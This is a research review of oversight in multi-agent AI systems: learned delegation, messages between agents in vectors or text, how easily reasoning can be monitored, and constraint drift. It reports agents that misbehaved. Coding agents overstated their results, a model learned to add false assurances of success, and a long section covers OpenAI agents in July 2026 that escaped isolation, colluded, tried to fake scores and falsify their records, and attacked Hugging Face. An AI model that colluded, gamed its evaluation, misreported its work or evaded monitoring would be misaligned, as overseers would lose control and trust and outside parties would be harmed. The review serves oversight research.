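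Farquhar and colleagues tried one multi-agent task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such deals but went back to honest bidding, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training hadn't produced lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it. Lindner said in 2025 that realistic demonstrations were the main thing missing, and that they would be easier to build than when the project began because developers had become better at training agents over many steps.

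For the iron review, an overseer would rate each instruction before the subagent carried it out. Slanting an instruction to get a flattering report would no longer earn the orchestrator more reward, unless the overseer rated slanted instructions highly. But people can't rate every instruction in every training run, so the overseer would nearly always be another model, and its judgement would limit both safety and skill. Treating a whole stage with a hundred subagents as a single step would require far fewer ratings, but the orchestrator could then cheat within the stage.

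### Acceptable steps that are hard to read

MONA preserves the part of the safety claim that concerns incentives. Training doesn't reward a step for helping a later one score well, even when the same network performs both, so it encourages the model to pursue the overall result only in ways the overseer can see and approve. The model may still make long-term plans because of goals it learned in earlier training, and MONA still rewards it for impressing whoever rates the current step.

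Factored cognition was meant to be transparent, with steps that a person could read and check. MONA only rewards steps that an overseer rates well, and an overseer might approve a dense page of statistics because the approach looks sound, without being able to follow it. The objective rewards clear writing only if the overseer values it.

MONA doesn't rule out hidden content either. In the loan task, the summary step gets no reward for hiding nationality in its summary, but the decision step still gets more reward if it finds a trace of it. Filan wondered why the decision step hadn't learned to use differences that appeared in the summaries by accident. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough, and that stronger training might have taught it to. Nationality took only two values in this data, and he thought a longer message would be much less likely to get through by chance.

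## Whether the messages between agents can be read and trusted

When one model hands parts of a job to others, the messages between them are often the best view people have of the work. Drexler relied on this when he accepted that the inside of each service might stay opaque. Nearly all the systems described so far exchange text, and according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems coordinate only through text. But researchers have started to connect models through vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally, which people can't read.

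### A chess engine that reports in vectors

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, connected a language model to the chess engine Lc0. The engine plays superbly but can't explain a move, while the language model has read a great deal about chess and plays badly. The combined system, LLAMIA, works like this:

1. The language model reasons in text about a position. At any point it can call the engine, either about the current position or about one that a possible move would lead to.
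2. The engine processes the position and returns a short text that lists its top moves, with a probability and an estimated value for each.
3. A small network, the bridge, takes 1,024 numbers from the engine's second-to-last layer. It converts them into 32 vectors of the kind the language model uses to represent words.
4. Those vectors enter the language model's context beside the text, like 32 extra words, and the model continues reasoning.

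The engine's weights stay frozen throughout training. In the first stage, the language model is frozen too, and only the bridge learns. The language model has to name the engine's move from the 32 vectors, so the bridge learns to produce vectors that this particular model can use. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the bridge and the language model together, using the result of each task.

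For comparison, Harini and colleagues trained the same language model in the same way with only the engine's text.

| | Text, with reinforcement learning | Vectors, without reinforcement learning | Text and vectors, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a human player's move | 45% | 51% | 53% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (1 is perfect) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting people find them (1 is perfect) | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
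| Commentary on a whole game | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The vectors helped on every task. Most of the gain disappeared when Harini and colleagues shuffled them, so it didn't come just from having 32 more positions in the context. LLAMIA also called the engine less often than the text-only system, 1.9 times per question instead of 2.9, which roughly offset the extra vectors.

Harini and colleagues conclude that putting the engine's knowledge into words is a structural bottleneck. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the text was a fixed list of a few top moves. They mention that the engine's state also contains probabilities for all the legal moves, which a program could have written out as text. The 32 vectors beat a short summary, but a longer summary might have closed some of the gap.

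As evidence, the vectors have one advantage over a written report, which can misdescribe the work behind it. They come from the state the engine uses to evaluate moves, and the engine never trains with the language model, so it can't learn to distort what it passes on. But nobody can check the vectors by reading them, and reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the bridge to suit the language model alone. LLAMIA still supplies the text summary, so a person can read part of the model's input.

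### Vectors between two language models

In LatentMAS, one language model reasons in internal vectors without writing words, then passes its KV cache to another model, which continues from there. The KV cache holds the numbers a model stores at every layer for each word it reads, so that it doesn't have to process the word again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that models with the same architecture can pass caches directly because their caches have the same shape.

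Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested what the receiver gets from the cache. They sometimes swapped it for one the sender had produced while working on a different problem. If U is the receiver's accuracy, the total effect of the message splits into two parts:

U(right message) − U(no message) = [U(wrong message) − U(no message)] + [U(right message) − U(wrong message)].

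With a small model on a set of mathematics problems, the message raised accuracy by 15 points. A message about a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from what the sender had worked out about the problem being solved. On easier school problems, accuracy fell by 1 point overall, because receiving any message lowered it by 6.17 points and the message's content raised it by 5.17.

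A person would notice immediately if a text message were about the wrong problem, but finding the same error in vectors takes an experiment. Even if the receiver scores better with the vectors, that doesn't show that they contained useful information from the sender. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to protect the integrity of the cache of vectors in transit, but that wouldn't reveal what the vectors mean.

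Developers may still choose vectors for their speed. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early experiments in which exchanging compressed caches was 8.5 times faster than exchanging text, and more accurate. A similar worry applies to reasoning inside a single model. Fortune (2026) reported that an architecture used in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

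### Can people read the text?

Text avoids these problems only if it stays readable. Most of the evidence concerns a model's chain of thought rather than its messages to other agents.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what happens when reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer. For a question x, training raises the probability of the right answer y,

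π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning z. Nothing in the formula favours a z that people can read. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training sets no limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language. Imitation does set one, because the model has to stay close to its examples.

The proof shows only what can happen. In the paper's experiments on small models, language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under imitation when the task required reasoning the original model couldn't already produce. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data also drifted in different ways. A model might therefore read another's reasoning poorly even if both were trained on the same tasks.

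They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that readability can't improve without costing performance. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but errs only once in a thousand attempts. Its drift is

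0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.37.

If the model errs once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06, even though its reasoning reads the same as before. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if reasoning would lead people to a wrong answer but now leads to the right one, its meaning must have changed. That may be true for some problems, but the theorem doesn't show that a model's reasoning has to become unreadable for the model to do well.

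They cite earlier findings that are more direct. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but the model less accurate. A 2025 study by Jose found that frontier models sometimes wrote passages that looked like nonsense, and did considerably worse when those passages were removed.

Unlike private reasoning, a delegated message has to be acted on by another model, which puts some pressure on the sender to keep to ordinary language. That pressure is weaker when the reader trains alongside the sender, as in RAO, than when the reader is frozen, as with Kimi K2.5. The closest evidence is an older experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). Their agents started with human language and then trained on a reward unrelated to language. The agents' messages remained useful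 to each other but drifted from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints.

Words can also stay readable while their meaning changes. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". A reader who took the word in its usual sense would have misunderstood the model's reasoning.

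### Does the report match the work?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents gave their users with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

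One agent reported that it had fixed a database by creating the missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. The report was easy to read but false, and a subagent could have sent the same one to an orchestrator.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the record. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. So written reports are fairly easy to check for someone who has the full record. K2.5's orchestrator doesn't have it, because it receives only the subagent's final message.

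Training can make reports worse if a judge relies on them. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model being trained to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. The judge gave the predictions higher scores, but they didn't become more accurate. RAO and the self-evaluating agents of Lyu and colleagues also reward subagents based on a model's judgement, so their judges need to look at the work itself.

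The orchestrator's reasoning might reveal why it wrote an instruction. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a monitor can use it to tell what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model answered questions about Astra's behaviour based on Astra's reasoning, actions or both.

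When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. In one test about health questions, a planted patient opinion influenced Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. When the monitor saw only actions, it did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though part of that improvement came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

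Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. This control makes the reasoning less trustworthy, because a model that has it could leave things out. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to.

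It isn't clear how much of this is due to reinforcement learning. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training. But OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and doesn't yet know why. It is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It also reports that Astra respects safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so being harder to monitor doesn't mean Astra behaves worse.

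The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. This training used no feedback from a monitor, and it restored useful signals in models whose reasoning had become compressed or obscured. It is not yet known whether the improvement survives later training.

### Thousands of readable messages

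In August 2026 the Gradient Institute published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct what happened even if every log is readable. The reasoning behind a decision is spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains it. Sometimes the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable, so there is no decisive mistake to find.

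In one example from mid-2025, four agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The file did much to spread the false belief, so someone who read only the messages would have missed how it spread. K2.5's subagents also left results for the orchestrator in a shared folder.

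Software can't yet reliably identify which agent or step caused a multi-agent system to fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test on failure logs from 127 such systems, in which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Presenting the logs better can help. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that turning a log into a graph of which steps influenced which raised the share of decisive steps found from 46.4% to 55.2% on one part of a benchmark.

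People have trouble checking even much shorter records. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors that had large effects. A display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They too were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

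That is worrying because most developers depend on people to check their systems. A survey of 86 deployed systems, also cited there, found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Kimi K2.6, by comparison, allows 4,000 steps.

### What delegation adds for an overseer

Delegation also gives people more to inspect. An agent that does the whole iron review alone may write almost no reasoning, as Astra sometimes does. An orchestrator must write instructions for each subagent, and each subagent must reply in writing. These messages count as actions, so they remain in the log even when the reasoning does not. Someone who suspects a slanted review can compare the orchestrator's instructions with its conclusions.

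Reid and colleagues note that a model can't solve some problems without writing particular things in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could carry out the reasoning a task depends on while appearing to write about something else. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning, because Astra can do far more without it than earlier models could.

A fresh context also forces the orchestrator to put information into text, because even a capable subagent can't work out which trial to read or which patient the review is for without being told. This works best for facts, since a subagent with the same weights may still guess which answer the orchestrator favors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that answers depended more on the written steps when they were given in separate contexts, but the models they tested split questions by following human examples and had not learned to do so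 from results.

No published experiment appears to measure how readable or faithful delegated messages are before and after an orchestrator is trained. One reason may be that few trained orchestrators are public. As of May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding products run several agents, but had not said whether they trained the orchestration.

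To test whether training makes an orchestrator's messages harder for outsiders to understand, researchers could save the orchestrator before and after training and have both versions divide the same tasks. People and models from other developers would then carry out the subtasks, seeing only the written instructions. If they did worse with the trained version's instructions while its usual subagents did better, the messages would have become more private. To test faithfulness, the researchers could compare subagents' reports with the records of their work, as Yang and colleagues did.

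### Making messages easier to audit

Reid and colleagues suggest that each handoff include a short form for the overseer, listing the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. They also suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and testing reviewers by planting known errors among the messages. A form makes omissions easier to notice, though the orchestrator could still fill it in misleadingly.

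*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents record each change in their beliefs, along with the evidence and its source. A filter would limit or reject changes with weak support. If three subagents in the iron review report that supplements help, the record would show whether they read three different trials or the same one. This position paper argues for the design but gives no evidence that the filter works.

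*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* tests whether agents mean the same thing by the same term. The agents apply each term to shared examples, and may use it in their reasoning only if they apply it in nearly the same way. Repeating the test later shows whether its meaning has drifted. Disagreement fell by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. The method can't detect a false report written in approved terms.

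It's less clear whether training should reward good messages. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep both the content of messages and monitors' scores out of the reward, so that agents don't learn to satisfy the monitor. In RAO's research task, however, the judge rewards clear subtasks. Agents rewarded for clear messages may learn to write ones that only look clear, but Sullivan and Koller's proof suggests that text left out of the reward can drift.

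Using frozen subagents from another developer may be a reasonable compromise. The orchestrator would have to write instructions that a model that wasn't trained with it can follow, and nobody would need to grade the wording. This would help keep messages readable, but it wouldn't guarantee that they are honest, because MONA's loan experiment showed that a frozen reader can still respond to hidden content.

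## The OpenAI agents that broke their isolation in July 2026

Checking the messages between agents is useful only if people know which agents can send them. More basically, both proposals depend on keeping the parts of a system separate. In factored cognition, whoever works on one piece sees little of the others, and Drexler's argument against collusion assumes that components have few ways to communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred of them then attacked another company.

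The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to break in and retrieve hidden data called a flag. The tasks were independent, and many were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

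METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents turned a shared service into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

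### What the agents worked on together

The agents with impossible tasks were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days on schemes to swap the target programs, falsify their records or interfere with the scoring. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had a general method by 13 July.

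The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these schemes. Agents hoped to find records of earlier runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system tag the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several tags, and the researchers had no time to check the tags in detail.

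The agents developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another agent with the same task, and wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate, "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. The agents also developed signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing actions, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a missing file, while another allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead.

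Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to run experiments that might crash them, and several runs did crash. Most of these volunteers probably thought they had little to lose. One still had a very large budget, but reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". This is still a problem for the safety claim, because each agent had its own task and score but worked towards a shared goal once it could communicate.

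Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. A scan of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

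The incident doesn't refute Drexler's argument that large groups find it hard to collude, because the July agents didn't meet most of his other conditions. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, many ran for days, and they could talk freely. The incident suggests that having many participants isn't enough by itself to protect against collusion.

### Had anyone trained them to cooperate?

OpenAI trains its frontier models to start a few subagents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. The ExploitGym agents were not using that tool, but OpenAI believes that their habit of improvising communication channels generalised from this training, in which cooperating with other agents was useful. Its reviewers also found rare cases during training where agents used improvised channels with the tool switched off and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that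 contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

So the case bears on learned delegation only indirectly. OpenAI based its explanation on a review of past training records and cited no comparison with a similar model trained without the tool. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the cause was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

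Other causes may have mattered as much. OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded the main model for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. ExploitGym also requires agents to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and tools of a released product. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often an ordinary orchestrator and its subagents would behave like this.

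But impossible tasks also occur outside security tests. An orchestrator that writes its own subtasks will sometimes write one that can't be done, and a subagent that gets no reward for admitting this has some incentive to look for another way. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work.

### What the records were worth afterwards

The agents' reasoning was often candid, which is encouraging for transparency. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened.

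Working out everything that had happened was much harder than noticing that something was wrong. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

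At least 96 of the records, about 7%, also contained false entries. Some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. Comparing a subagent's report with the record of its work, as Yang and colleagues did with coding agents, is a good check only if the subagent can't alter the record.

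### Rules that weaken on the way down

A system can be less safe than its parts even when every agent keeps to its channel. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes "constraint drift", in which a safety rule weakens as work passes between agents. Suppose a user asks a team of coding agents to fix a login fault without deleting anything outside the login code. One agent summarises the rule as "clean up irrelevant files", the next deletes a failing test, and the last reports success, each having followed the instruction it received.

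Li and colleagues identify five places where this can happen: memory, delegated authority, the flow of information, the record of why an action was allowed, and training that rewards success. Their paper is a position paper, and the taxonomy is more useful for diagnosing failures than for estimating how common they are. They propose storing each rule outside the conversation, in a signed form, and having software check every critical action against the current rules before it happens. A summary can then distort a rule's wording without changing what the software permits.

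They would train agents inside the same limits. If U(τ) is the usefulness of a run τ, and mⱼ(τ) measures how well the run preserved the j-th safety condition, training looks for the run with the highest

U(τ), among runs where mⱼ(τ) ≥ εⱼ for every j,

where εⱼ is the minimum standard. The usual alternative subtracts a penalty for each violation. If deleting a failing test raises the reward by 0.3 and the penalty is 0.2, training still favours deleting it. Under a strict limit, no gain in reward can pay for the violation.

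Li and colleagues sketch a proof that every critical action in such a system will have passed all the checks. The proof assumes that the software detects every critical action and assesses its effects correctly. The July agents succeeded by finding routes that OpenAI's controls did not cover, so the first assumption is hard to meet.

### A careful orchestrator with a careless subagent

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how a subagent's mistakes affect the whole system. They invented 180 facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, and stored the genuine record of each in files alongside one or more forgeries. A careful reader could notice that every forgery in the table below was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that all genuine records had. A system failed if it gave the forged answer to a question it had answered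 correctly without the forgery.

They ran the test in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in a simple system of their own. In Claude Code, the strong model Opus 5 delegated to the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator delegates to weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to equal model |
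|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one expert's note | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, one expert's note | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Their own system, several sources repeating the claim | 0 of 540 | not tested | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

Delegating to an equally strong subagent made almost no difference, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failures. Delegating over files without a forgery caused no failures.

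The title is somewhat too strong. With five forged documents, Claude Code failed about half as often as Haiku did alone, so the orchestrator caught some of the mistakes. Some forgeries also fooled the strong models when they read the documents themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice 172 times out of 180 this way, so delegation could hardly have made its results worse. Delegation increases failures when the subagent accepts a forgery that the orchestrator would have caught.

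Wang and Mannby could read the reports that Haiku, the subagent, sent to Opus 5, the orchestrator. When Opus 5 opened the five-document forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance every time. Haiku mentioned this in 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the 84 that left out the warning. With the single expert's note, it was wrong after 4 of the 55 reports that included the warning and 16 of the 125 that left it out. That difference could easily be chance, so it isn't clear how much of the harm comes from lost warnings.

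In a separate simulation, five strong models that had to rely on a report from a worker misled by an attacker were wrong 95% to 98% of the time. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 attempts. Ought's film judges had the same difficulty. Giving the orchestrator the source solves the problem, but doing so for every subtask would undo much of the saving from delegation. Two fixes that require less work did about as well in the commercial setting. Failures fell from 15 of 40 to 3 when a verifier required a quotation from the original record, and to 1 when the verifier was only told that the files might be unreliable.

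These results complicate the case for mixing models to avoid shared blind spots. A subagent that runs on a different but weaker model adds blind spots that the orchestrator didn't have.

### When the delegate knows more and wants something else

In economists' standard account of delegation, a principal gives a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and who may have other aims. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that orchestrators and subagents fit this account. A subagent has read material that the orchestrator hasn't, and nobody can determine its aims by inspecting its weights. It may misrepresent what it is before it gets the task (hidden information), or do something other than what the principal wants afterwards (hidden action). Rauba et al. call the gap between what the principal wanted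 and what it gets the agency loss.

Their example is a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the worker digs. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a good find, and slacking gives one third. With a fixed wage, which is zero in this simple case, the worker slacks and the owner can expect

1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000.

A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile, and the owner can then expect

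2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ $1,433.

The bonus works because the owner can recognise gold. The agents in ExploitGym also stood to be rewarded for a result, and they put a great deal of effort into faking how they had got it. In the iron review, an orchestrator that hasn't read a trial can't easily tell a good report from a merely convincing one, so a bonus for good reports may partly reward persuasion.

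Private information is almost unavoidable when subagents have their own contexts, but conflicting aims are harder to establish. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models deceived people or protected themselves, though many of those tests were designed to create a conflict. Agency loss can also occur without conflicting aims. Nothing suggests that Haiku wanted Opus 5 to be wrong, and better incentives do little for a reader who overlooks a warning. The theory also implies that self-interested agents should try to benefit from each other's work while doing little for the group, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding among the July agents. A principal who assumes that its delegates will look after only themselves could be unprepared for delegates that help one another against its wishes.

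### Limits that don't depend on the task

The July agents had no common task to divide, so the incident does not show that dividing up work makes agents dangerous. Each agent had a narrow job, a limited budget and clear instructions about which method to use, which is close to Drexler's description of a bounded service. These limits defined where the agents should stop, but only permissions and the isolation of their environment could enforce them, and both had gaps.

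On this view, enforcement keeps a part bounded, and decomposition by itself contributes little. OpenAI's plans since the incident follow the same reasoning. It is restricting network access around each agent's environment and, separately, around the wider cluster, and isolating or replacing the services that agents share. It is also adding controls to keep agents from changing their own boundaries. OpenAI intends these layers to be independent because it now assumes that capable agents may get through any one of them.

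Enforcement limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't affect whether the agent's report is true. In the Claude Code experiment, Wang and Mannby had removed the orchestrator's access to the files. The restriction worked as intended, and because of it the orchestrator never saw the signs of forgery.

Decomposition can still help, because smaller jobs need fewer permissions. A subagent that reads one iron trial needs only that document and somewhere to write its report. An agent that does the whole review alone needs the web, all the papers and perhaps the patient's medical history, and withholding any of these would stop the work. A good split therefore makes strict limits practical, but somebody has to impose them.

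With a trained orchestrator, it matters who decides what each subagent may access. If the orchestrator decides, training on results will favour generous permissions whenever they raise the score. Software outside the model can set a limit instead, much as Uno-Orchestra restricts its planner to a fixed list of workers and operations. The orchestrator can then learn different ways to divide the work, but it can't learn to give a subagent more access than the limit allows.
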